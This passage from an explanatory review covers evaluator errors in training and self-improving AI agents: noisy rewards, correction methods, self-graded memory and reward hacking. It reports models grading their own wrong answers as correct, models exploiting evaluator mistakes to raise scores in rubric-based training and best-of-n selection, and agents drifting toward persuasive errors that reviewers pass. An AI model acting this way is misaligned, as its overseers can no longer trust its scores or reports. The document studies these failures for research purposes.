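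Label errors also did less harm when they were concentrated in whole groups than when they were scattered across individual answers. At a 10% error rate, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, against 0.900 with clean labels. Inverting individual verdicts at the same rate gave 0.864, though only two runs support that figure. When a whole group is inverted, the update for that problem points in exactly the wrong direction, but updates from correctly labelled encounters largely cancel it. Individual inversions scramble the ranking within many more groups.

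Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, trying 25 combinations between 5% and 50%, nearly all with a single run. Best scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.781. For each problem, one random draw decided whether all passes became fails, and a second decided whether all fails became passes. If only one change happens, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. If both happen, the ranking of the answers reverses. Swapping the false positive and false negative rates leaves the chances of these outcomes unchanged, so the experiment cannot show which error is worse.

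### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates might be able to undo the damage by adjusting the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two such adjustments in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

Their backward correction applies to each verdict the same inversion that recovers a true success rate from a recorded one:

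corrected reward = (recorded reward − false positive rate) ÷ J

With a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, J is 0.5, so the corrected reward is (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 for a pass and (0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = −0.4 for a fail. Right answers now earn 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and wrong answers earn 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as they would with a perfect evaluator. But the correction also widens the gap between the two possible rewards from 1 to 2, which doubles the noise along with the signal, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become huge.

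The forward correction avoids the division and requires only the false negative rate. It weights each pass by that rate (here 0.3) and each fail by that rate minus 1 (here −0.7). The average weight is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for right answers and 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5, or −J, for wrong answers. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes to right answers.

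Neither correction works if a developer feeds the corrected rewards into GRPO, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. This turns rewards of 1.6 and −0.4 into the same values as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected rewards directly to the update step.

The system estimates the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based maths checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. The model rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and classifies 10 as correct, which suggests that about 100 of the 600 were wrongly rejected. If all 400 accepted answers were right, about 500 answers were right in total, so the false negative rate is 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. The system repeats the estimate as training proceeds and smooths it over time.

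Cai and colleagues tested this on four small models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over six maths benchmarks and five runs.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker plus rechecks | Checker plus rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
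| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Using the rechecks only to overturn rejections lowered the result for three of the four models, perhaps because the second model also accepted some wrong answers.

It isn't obvious why the corrections help. Both replace the rewards 1 and 0 with two other fixed numbers, which adds no information about any individual answer. Under the assumed noise model, the uncorrected rewards already push the model in the right direction on average. The benefit may come from bypassing GRPO's normalisation, which affects how much weight easy and hard problems receive.

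The corrections also depend on the estimated rates. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong estimates, the backward correction got worse as the estimates rose above the true values, because overestimates made the divisor too small. The forward correction changed little.

In a harsher test, the false negative rate was 5% for answers in standard formats and 45% for answers in unusual ones. The false positive rate was 20% for both, so J was positive for both. Training without correction still lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the backward correction the score rose to 31.2%, and with the forward correction it rose to 31.9%. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee improvement when errors depend on features of the answer, though the corrections still worked in this one test.

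### Wrong labels that repeat

Other studies report much more damage from wrong labels. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of evaluator errors in this kind of training and argue that most of the disagreement disappears once the type of error is specified.

Results can look very good despite random label errors. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, when training reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were clean. When training reversed the rewards on 50% of questions, the model failed to learn, as expected when J is zero.

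Zhu and Kang's experiments, as Gupta and Joshi describe them, used a different kind of error, replacing correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. The average score over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Random errors can lower scores by as much or more. The model's own errors differed in that the forward correction failed on them even when it was given the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

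An overall error rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of label error that affect learning differently. When a reference answer is wrong, the evaluator makes the same mistake every time the question comes up. It rejects the right answer and rewards one particular wrong answer, which the model already tends to give, and more samples of that question strengthen the mistake. Plesner and colleagues redrew their label errors each time a problem came up, so a problem labelled wrongly in one pass was usually labelled correctly in the next. If the evaluator reverses every verdict on a question, it rewards many different wrong answers, so the model has no single one to converge on.

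Judges can also repeat the same mistakes, because their errors often depend on wording or style. Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures don't establish a universal threshold. If 80% of answers are right, a judge that passes everything is 80% accurate but has a J of zero. Accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor predictor of how much training will help. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a far more accurate checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

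J alone can't show whether learning will tolerate the errors either. For one language-model judge in Cai and colleagues' work, Gupta and Joshi report a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, so J is about 0.5. If the judge used in training had similar rates and its errors were independent of the answer, every model should have improved, only more slowly. But Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% to 8.7%. The most likely explanation is that the judge favoured some kinds of wrong answer. Plesner and colleagues also saw a large difference between judges. In a single run with each, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

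Some results conflict even when the kind of error is specified. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4, a value at which theory predicts only slower learning. In another set of experiments, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty and left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

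Even completely random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model may have seen the benchmark before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gain to side effects of the training algorithm or to the strength of the original model. Under any of these explanations, a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the labels.

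This matters for the whole literature because 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of evaluators for agents that carry out long tasks.

### When one label can become a rule

In weight training, a single wrong verdict moves the model very slightly, and thousands of others can outweigh it. An agent that edits its own prompt or memory learns in much larger steps, because it can turn the same verdict into a rule for every later case. If the refund shop wrongly records a failure on a holiday return, the agent may write a rule against the 60-day limit and follow it until something removes it.

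J is a poor guide to how many recorded failures are false alarms, because it ignores how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an evaluator records 15% of successes as failures (false negatives) and 20% of failures as successes (false positives). If the agent gets 70% of tickets right, the evaluator records 10.5% of all tickets as failures by mistake and another 24% correctly, so 30% of recorded failures are false alarms. If the agent gets 95% right, that share rises to 78%, but J is 0.65 in both cases. If the agent revises its rules after every recorded failure, a growing share of its revisions will therefore be responses to work that was correct as its success rate rises.

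*PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (Xu, 2026) compared several policies for deciding when feedback should trigger a prompt edit. The policies borrow from PID control, an engineering method that steers a system by its current error, accumulated error and recent change in error. In one of three small games, Qwen3-14B had to learn which colour went with odd numbers and which with even numbers, and the rule reversed about every 30 steps. The feedback was wrong 10% of the time. Whenever the policy allowed an edit, a second call to the same model rewrote the prompt using up to eight recent examples.

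The simplest policy edited the prompt after every recorded error. A second policy kept a running total, multiplying it by 0.9 at each step, adding 1 for an error, and editing the prompt when the total reached 1.5. A single error isn't enough to reach 1.5, but a second error within six steps is. A third policy used the same trigger but then checked the next five results, and restored the old prompt if the error rate had risen by at least 15 percentage points.

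Over five runs of 120 steps, the model was right 47.8% of the time with no edits. Editing after every error raised this to 90.2% with about 20 edits, and the running-total policy reached 89.7% with 10. The policy that could restore old prompts reached 83.3% with about 7. In a game of guessing a hidden number, the running-total policy again did about as well as editing after every error, with an average miss of 4.4 against 4.7, and used 39 edits instead of 64.

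Waiting for a second error therefore avoided about half of the edits in the colour game with almost no loss of accuracy. But reacting to every error worked about as well, so the study provides little evidence that isolated wrong labels do lasting damage. Mistakes are unusually easy to recover from in its games, because feedback arrives at every step, the same few inputs keep returning, and each edit rewrites one short prompt. A bad rule quickly produces visible errors and is removed. A memory with hundreds of rules isn't rewritten as regularly, so a wrong rule about holiday returns could remain for months before another holiday return reveals the error.

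It is hard to tell when to restore an old prompt if the check uses noisy labels. With five results, one more recorded error than before the edit raises the recorded error rate by 20 points, enough to undo a good change. If 10% of labels are wrong, the chance of at least one wrong label among five is 41%. A longer trial period would make the comparison more reliable but leave a bad edit in place for longer.

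Xu tested only random label flips, which are the easiest errors to overcome by waiting for more feedback. Suppose instead that customers who receive a holiday refund regularly reopen their tickets to ask when the money will arrive. These false failures add up until the agent rewrites a correct rule. Requiring more failures before a rewrite only delays the mistake. The shop would have to check some of those tickets by hand or stop counting questions about payment dates as failures.

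## What happens when an agent grades the experience it stores?

If no customer, test or reviewer labels the outcome, an agent can still learn by grading its own work. The refund agent could reread each conversation, decide whether it applied the policy correctly, and store the episode with that grade. Learning tolerates randomly flipped labels fairly well, but the agent's grading errors would not be random. If it wrongly believes the 30-day limit applies to holiday purchases, it will refuse a valid claim and, because of the same belief, grade the refusal as correct.

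*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in detail. It is a preprint, and many of the measurements below come from it alone.

### How a grade affects later decisions

In the loop that Asadolahi and colleagues study, each memory holds a task, the agent's answer and the grade the agent gave that answer. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves memories of similar tasks, answers, grades its answer and stores the result. The model's weights stay fixed, but the grades influence which past answers it imitates.

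In the resulting fault, called the "Echo Gap", wrong memories have higher grades than they deserve, and the most overrated of them have the most influence on later decisions. A wrong grade that the agent never uses is ordinary miscalibration, not an Echo Gap.

If a system is more likely to retrieve memories with high grades, then the more overrated a wrong memory is, the more influence it will have, almost by definition. A wrong memory deserves a grade of zero, so its grade is the amount by which it is overrated. The important evidence is therefore how often agents give their wrong answers good grades.

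A memory's influence is the chance that the agent retrieves it, multiplied by the weight the agent gives it after reading. An inflated grade can raise either factor.

An agent might retrieve memories with probability proportional to e^(grade/T), where a smaller T favors high grades more strongly. With T = 0.5, a memory graded 1 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be retrieved as one graded 0. If a store holds 80 right and 20 wrong memories, and the agent accurately grades the right ones 1 and the wrong ones 0, the wrong ones make up 20 ÷ (20 + 80 × 7.4) = 3.3% of retrievals. If the agent grades the wrong ones 1 as well, their share rises to 20%, about six times as much.

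Many systems retrieve memories by similarity alone, so grades don't affect which memories come up. The agent may still see the grade and rely more heavily on a memory marked as a success. If it gives successes four times the weight of failures, a failure wrongly marked as a success has four times the influence it should. If grades also affect retrieval, the two effects multiply, and wrong memories in this example would have about 24 times the influence they would have with accurate grades. These figures depend on assumed weights, and experiments would be needed to find out how much real agents trust the grades they read.

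### How often models endorse their own mistakes

Leniency is the share of an agent's wrong answers that it grades as correct. Asadolahi and colleagues had each model answer factual questions and grade its own answers without seeing the reference answers, which they used only afterward to measure leniency.

| Model | Leniency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 26% to 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 49% to 58% |
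| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 36% to 47% |

The paper warns against reading the results as a ranking, because the true answers were not determined in the same way for every model. But the figures show that the problem occurs in more than one company's models and persists in a large model.

The 31% leniency figure for Claude Haiku is doubtful. Elsewhere the paper describes a pooled store of 300 Haiku memories in which the model graded 144 answers as correct, but only 15 of those were. The other 129 were wrong. At most 285 of the 300 answers could have been wrong, so the model graded at least 45% of the wrong answers in that store as correct.

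About 90% of the endorsed answers in that store were wrong, mostly because the model rarely knew the answer in the first place.

### When wrong memories lead to more wrong memories

A wrong memory can cause a new wrong answer, which the agent may endorse and store. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes error propagation, where an existing mistake affects later behaviour, from error reproduction, where a faulty rule shapes new episodes and the agent then writes the same fault into a new rule. The new rule would remain even if the original were deleted.

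Asadolahi and colleagues model the process with a few equations. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, where a trusted memory is one the agent graded as correct. The agent's error rate is

e = e0 + κp

where e0 is its error rate when all trusted memories are right, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly wrong memories affect its answers. With κ = 0.38, going from entirely right to entirely wrong memories raises the error rate by 38 percentage points.

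New memories then enter the trusted store in two streams. Wrong answers enter at a rate of e × leniency. Right answers enter at a rate of (1 − e) × sensitivity, where sensitivity is the share of right answers that the agent grades as correct. The wrong share among new trusted memories is therefore

e × leniency ÷ [e × leniency + (1 − e) × sensitivity]

Suppose e0 is 0.30, leniency is 0.40 and sensitivity is 0.90. If memories had no effect on the agent's answers, 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of all attempts would be stored as wrong memories and 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% as right ones. Wrong memories would then make up 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.63) = 16% of those stored.

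Now let κ be 0.38. When 16% of the agent's trusted memories are wrong, its error rate rises from 30% to 36.1%, and 20.1% of the new trusted memories are wrong. This raises the error rate again, and the share of wrong memories climbs to 21.1%, then 21.4%, and settles at about 21.5%, with the agent failing on 38% of tasks.

The process settles because each extra percentage point of wrong memories adds only about 0.27 points to the wrong share of the next batch. In general, a balance is stable if

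κ × leniency × sensitivity ÷ [e × leniency + (1 − e) × sensitivity]² < 1

with e taken at the balance point. If one extra point of wrong memories adds more than one point to the next batch, the wrong share moves away from the balance.

For wrong memories to fill the store, e0 + κ must also be at least 1, so that an agent with only wrong memories would fail every task. If κ were 0.75 in this example, a store that began less than 80% wrong would settle at 40% wrong, while one that began above 80% would rise to 100%. If κ were above about 0.79, every store would end up entirely wrong.

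To see where a real agent falls, Asadolahi and colleagues tested one on the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a database benchmark. The agent turns each question into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the benchmark compares the query's result with that of a reference query. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes, along with the grade it had given each one.

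Leniency was 76% and sensitivity 90%, so the self-grades barely separated wrong answers from right ones. The error rate was 32% when the four retrieved episodes included no trusted wrong answers, and it rose with the number of such answers, with a fitted κ of about 0.38. With these values, the model predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, compared with 28% without feedback. The observed share was 42%. The agent was in the stable regime, and a takeover would have required a κ of about 0.68 with its other values unchanged.

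The close match is weaker evidence for feedback than it appears. The agent failed on 46% of the questions. At that error rate, a grader with 76% leniency and 90% sensitivity produces a store that is 42% wrong, whatever caused the errors. A version of the agent with no memory failed on 47.6%, and if the same grader had sorted its answers, about 43% of the trusted ones would have been wrong with no feedback involved.

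The case for feedback therefore depends on the low error rate after clean retrievals. But questions with clean retrievals may simply be easier. Retrieval returns similar questions, so a confusing column name that made the agent fail on those will probably make it fail on the new question too. Asadolahi and colleagues found that κ stayed between 0.32 and 0.40 within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, which rules out broad differences in difficulty as the explanation but not differences within a level.

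Another of the paper's own checks suggests that part of κ measures shared difficulty, or how hard the question was. Recalculating κ with the eight most similar episodes instead of four, without rerunning the agent, raised it to 0.44. The agent had never read the additional four episodes, so they can't have caused its errors. However, the increase is small and has no uncertainty interval.

### Why another judge helped little

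A better test of whether the grades matter would change only the grades. That requires a way to tell which grades are wrong, and the obvious candidate is a second model acting as judge.

A second judge helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the agent's. Suppose the agent has marked 40 wrong answers as correct, and the judge passes 40% of all wrong answers. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it will pass 16 of the 40 and catch 24. If the two make the same mistakes, the judge will pass all 40.

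Asadolahi and colleagues turn this into what they call the Error-Independence Assumption. A signal for correcting grades must track the truth, and its errors must not correlate with the errors in the self-grades. They prove a version of it for a correction that moves each stored grade part of the way towards the second opinion. Let V be the variance of the self-grade's errors. Let β be the part of those errors that the second opinion repeats on average, and N the variance of its remaining errors. With the best step size, the correction removes this share of V:

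(1 − β)²V ÷ [(1 − β)²V + N]

If N is a quarter of V, a second opinion that repeats none of the agent's errors (β = 0) removes 80% of the variance. One that repeats half of them removes 50%, and one that repeats 90% removes about 4%. At β = 1, no step size helps. Any β below 1 allows some improvement, so the proof needs a weaker condition than the assumption's name suggests. However, choosing the right step size takes information about the errors that isn't available in a deployed system.

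They then tried using several second opinions to correct the grades on Claude Haiku's stored factual answers. The last column of the table shows how well the grades correlated with the truth after each correction. The correlation was 0.22 beforehand.

| Source of the second opinion | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with self-grade errors | Grades' correlation with the truth after correction |
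|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering repeatedly | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Retrieval-based verifier | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The strongest judge, GPT-5.4, improved the grades only slightly, and the smallest judge made them worse. Averaging the three judges' grades did no better than using the strongest judge alone. Averaging cancels out mistakes that judges make independently, but the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even a combination fitted to the true answers, which a deployed system couldn't do, reached a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth.

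The retrieval-based verifier looks up external evidence before judging an answer. It lowered the grades of 123 of the 144 endorsed memories but none of the 15 correct ones, which raised the share of correct memories in the trusted store from 10% to 71%. Lowering 123 grades at random would have removed about 13 of the 15 correct memories, so the improvement came from which memories the verifier downgraded.

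The simplest explanation for the verifier's result is that it could look up facts the other judges had to remember, which made it by far the most accurate. This comparison doesn't show that independent errors were the reason. Across the table, the corrected grades closely follow accuracy but are barely related to error correlation. Repeated answers from the same model had the least correlated errors but improved the grades by only 0.06.

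In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that proposes new written skills and a gate that accepts a skill only if it passes every check. They prove that if the checks' errors are independent, their false acceptance rates multiply, so two checks that each accept 20% of harmful skills would together accept only 4%. If both checks accept the same harmful skills, the combined rate stays at 20%.

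Their data show that a second check can add nothing even when its errors are only weakly correlated with the first one's. In 479 comparisons between a proposed skill and the current one, tests visible to the agent wrongly approved 209 proposals. A score based on private tests and on checks of how a program's outputs should relate to each other wrongly approved 12. The correlation between their errors was only 0.164, but requiring a proposal to pass the visible tests as well changed no verdicts, because those tests also approved all 12. In the full runs, private tests alone reproduced all 324 decisions of the complete gate.

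Cheng and colleagues also tried a gate in which the agent judged its own repaired programs. Over eight runs of 12 rounds each, the agent with this gate scored 0.736 on average, compared with 0.775 for an agent that never changed its skill. About half of the updates the gate accepted lowered the next score. With a gate that used real tests, the agent scored even lower, at 0.713, because the system applied each accepted skill to every type of task. Limiting the same skills to the type of task they came from raised the score to 0.816.

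An agent that looks for faults in its own memory has the same difficulty as a judge without new evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) altered values in the memory of an agent that answers questions about long dialogues with images. The changes raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When the model had to diagnose these failures without being told its answers were wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of cases. When told, it mostly attributed the failures to the step that wrote the answer, because the altered record appeared to support the answer.

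### Correcting grades with execution results

For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues used evidence from running the queries. Their method, LUCID, lowers an episode's stored grade from 1 to 0 if the query fails, times out or gives different results on two runs. It does the same if the result is empty when the question should have an answer, or if the query filters on a name that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another episode. LUCID has no access to the reference query, leaves the stored text unchanged and requires no extra model calls.

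LUCID misses most wrong queries because many of them run without trouble and return a plausible table. Correcting grades can still help if the episodes LUCID flags are usually wrong. Suppose lowering the grade of a wrong memory brings a gain g and lowering the grade of a right one does harm h. Flagging then helps on balance when the share of flagged episodes that are wrong exceeds h ÷ (g + h), which is 50% if g and h are equal. Of 649 flagged episodes, 90% were wrong, compared with 46% of all episodes.

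| Version of the agent | First task order | Second task order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

LUCID beat uncorrected self-grades by 1.9 percentage points in the first task order (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and by 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). Both intervals exclude zero, the first only narrowly. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions, not variation between runs, which two task orders are too few to measure.

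The two versions differed only in their stored grades, so comparing them gives better evidence that false grades do harm than the fitted value of κ does. The comparison doesn't show that the harm compounds over time, because correcting the grades would also help an agent that trusted a wrong memory only once. The experiment also had no version with entirely correct grades, so we can't tell how much of the damage LUCID repaired.

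Self-graded memory still beat no memory by an average of 1.6 points, but Asadolahi and colleagues give no interval for that difference. If it is about as uncertain as LUCID's advantage, which has an interval of plus or minus 1.7 points in each order, the gain could be close to zero. At the least, a store in which 42% of the trusted memories were wrong did not visibly hurt performance overall.

### When self-graded memory helps

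Papers on other systems report clearer gains from self-graded experience. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses a language model to label each finished attempt as a success or failure, without a reference answer. The agent then writes short strategies from the successes and warnings from the failures, and retrieves them for similar tasks.

With memory, the success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, rose from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 34.2% to 38.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results tables don't include uncertainty intervals, and these gains alone don't show whether the agents used the content of the memories.

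On WebArena's shopping tasks, the judge's verdicts were right 72.7% of the time. The agent succeeded on roughly 40% to 50% of those tasks, so the verdicts were more informative than marking every attempt a failure, which would have been right 50% to 60% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues also replaced the judge with true labels and flipped a chosen share of them at random. Success rates were similar for label accuracies between 70% and 90%. They conclude that the system is robust to noisy verdicts, which agrees with the results on independent label errors in weight training. The test doesn't cover the error behind the Echo Gap. Random flips are equally likely to affect clumsy and convincing failures, whereas a judge that shares the agent's beliefs will regularly approve the convincing ones.

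*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that the benefit depends on the task. The researchers started three agents with 100 to 180 stored examples each and varied which new answers were added to memory. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one classified attacks on a network. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

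| Answers added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the known solution | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Having a model approve the experiences to be stored nearly doubled the health-record agent's accuracy, made almost no difference to the network agent, and made the driving agent perform worse than if it had stored nothing new. All three agents performed best when approval was based on known solutions.

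In the health-record experiment, the evaluator approved 1,781 of the agent's answers to 2,392 questions, although only about 750 answers were right. At least 1,000 of the approved memories were therefore wrong, yet the agent still improved greatly. This may be because each memory contains code for searching the records, and code that gives the wrong answer can still show which tables exist and how to join them. Storing every answer lowered accuracy, however, so even this lenient evaluator's rough selection helped.

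Asadolahi and colleagues don't dispute ReasoningBank's gains. They argue that self-graded memory helps when answers that look right usually are right, and becomes risky when they often aren't. This depends partly on what the grader can see. If the refund agent checks whether a payment went through, the payment record will show a failure regardless of what the agent believed. If it checks whether it applied the right policy, it can only repeat the interpretation that led to its decision. Recalled facts are the hardest to grade, because a wrong date looks just like a right one. Database queries fall in between, because a crash is obvious but a plausible table of wrong numbers isn't.

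So a developer could let the agent grade whatever leaves a visible trace and get outside evidence for the rest. To tell the two apart, the developer needs trusted verdicts on a sample that includes answers the agent endorsed, since those contain the harmful errors.

Correct grades don't guarantee useful memories. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave a version of ReasoningBank the true outcome of every stored attempt and compared it with an agent without memory on eight sets of tasks. Memory raised the average score from 79.5 to 81.7 but lowered the score on four of the eight sets.

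Lee and colleagues had a language model examine 355 cases, from five memory systems, in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. The model attributed 70 of these failures to a stored lesson that was itself wrong, and another 114 to lessons that the agent applied in the wrong situation, misused or followed while a better one was available. It found no link to memory in the remaining 171. Some such failures are expected, since an agent without memory also sometimes fails tasks it has solved before. Even a correct success label doesn't identify which of the agent's actions caused the success, so the system has to guess, and it stores a wrong lesson when it guesses incorrectly.

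## Why does a fixed evaluator become less accurate as the agent adapts to it?

An evaluator can start making more mistakes without changing, because its error rate depends on the answers it judges. Its false positive rate is an average over wrong answers, some of which are harder to catch. If the agent produces more of the hard ones, the false positive rate rises.

Suppose the refund shop has a language model review its agent's decisions. The reviewer accepts 5% of ordinary wrong decisions and 90% of persuasive ones, in which the agent cites a real policy that doesn't apply to the case. At first, persuasive errors make up 2% of wrong decisions, so the false positive rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90% = 6.7%. Some months later, the reviewer would still give the same verdict on every old case, but persuasive errors make up 60% of wrong decisions, so the rate is 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 90% = 56%.

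Correcting an agent's recorded success rate with an outdated reviewer error rate can make it less accurate. Suppose the agent gets 60% of decisions right, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the correct decisions and wrongly accepts 56% of the incorrect ones. The recorded success rate is then 76%. Correcting it with the old false positive rate of 6.7% gives 84%, which is even further from the true 60%.

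Persuasive errors can spread even if the agent doesn't aim for them. If 980 of 1,000 wrong decisions are ordinary errors and 20 are persuasive ones, a reviewer that passes 5% of the ordinary errors and 90% of the persuasive ones will pass 49 and 18 respectively. Persuasive errors then rise from 2% of the agent's wrong decisions to 27% of those the loop stores as successes. If the agent's next mistakes had the same mix as the stored ones, another round of review would raise the share to 87%, because each round multiplies the ratio of persuasive to ordinary errors by 18 (90 ÷ 5). Real agents don't reproduce the stored mix this closely, so the shift would be slower.

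An evaluator's accuracy can vary widely between sets of cases even before an agent adapts to it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories.

### Training on the score

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums with decimals, planted errors in the checker, and tracked its error rates during training. When they flipped verdicts at random, the error rates stayed constant. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from and stalled below the level it reached with an accurate checker.

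In other runs, the checker passed any answer containing a particular word, and the damage depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report that one word left the model solving 64.3% of problems, while another took it from 85.6% to 0.6%. The first was a harmless-looking word that fitted into the model's ordinary working, but the second came with a different way of answering that usually gave the wrong answer.

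The checker's initial error rate did little to predict whether training would collapse. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the initial false positive rate was very low. In one comparison, errors distributed asymmetrically around the right answer caused a collapse, while symmetric errors only stalled training, even though there were more of them.

Evaluators with natural errors show a similar pattern. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes instead of doing the task better. During training, a language model checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers asked three stronger models whether the answers met the criteria that this evaluator had newly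 credited.

With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. This share isn't a false positive rate, and it could rise just because the model being trained was running out of real improvements. But the evaluator's scores also kept climbing while the stronger models' scores levelled off, so it must have been crediting more criteria that the answers didn't meet. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model being trained peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training score didn't reveal this decline, since it was at or near its highest at the end of every run.

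The evaluator kept making much the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a criterion, but it made them more often. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports the same divergence for counselling and creative writing, where scores from a learned model of human preferences rose steadily while quality fell on separate benchmarks.

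### Choosing the best-scoring answer

An agent can exploit an evaluator without training. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, but also one that the evaluator badly overrates.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a made-up example with five possible answers. The evaluator ranks the three most common answers correctly, but it gives its two highest scores to low-quality answers that the model writes 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. The averages below follow from the example's probabilities.

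| Candidates | Average score from the evaluator | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Compared with taking the first answer, choosing the highest-scoring of eight more than doubles true quality, but choosing the highest-scoring of 100 makes it slightly worse, even though the score is higher still. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking in selection by the point where true quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall in quality in experiments with real reward models.

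The shape of the curve depends on where the errors are. In a second version of Wahi's example, the evaluator overrates the most common answer, and more selection lowers quality from the start. If an evaluator adds the same amount to every score, selection does no harm, because the ranking is still correct.

### Revising after seeing the score

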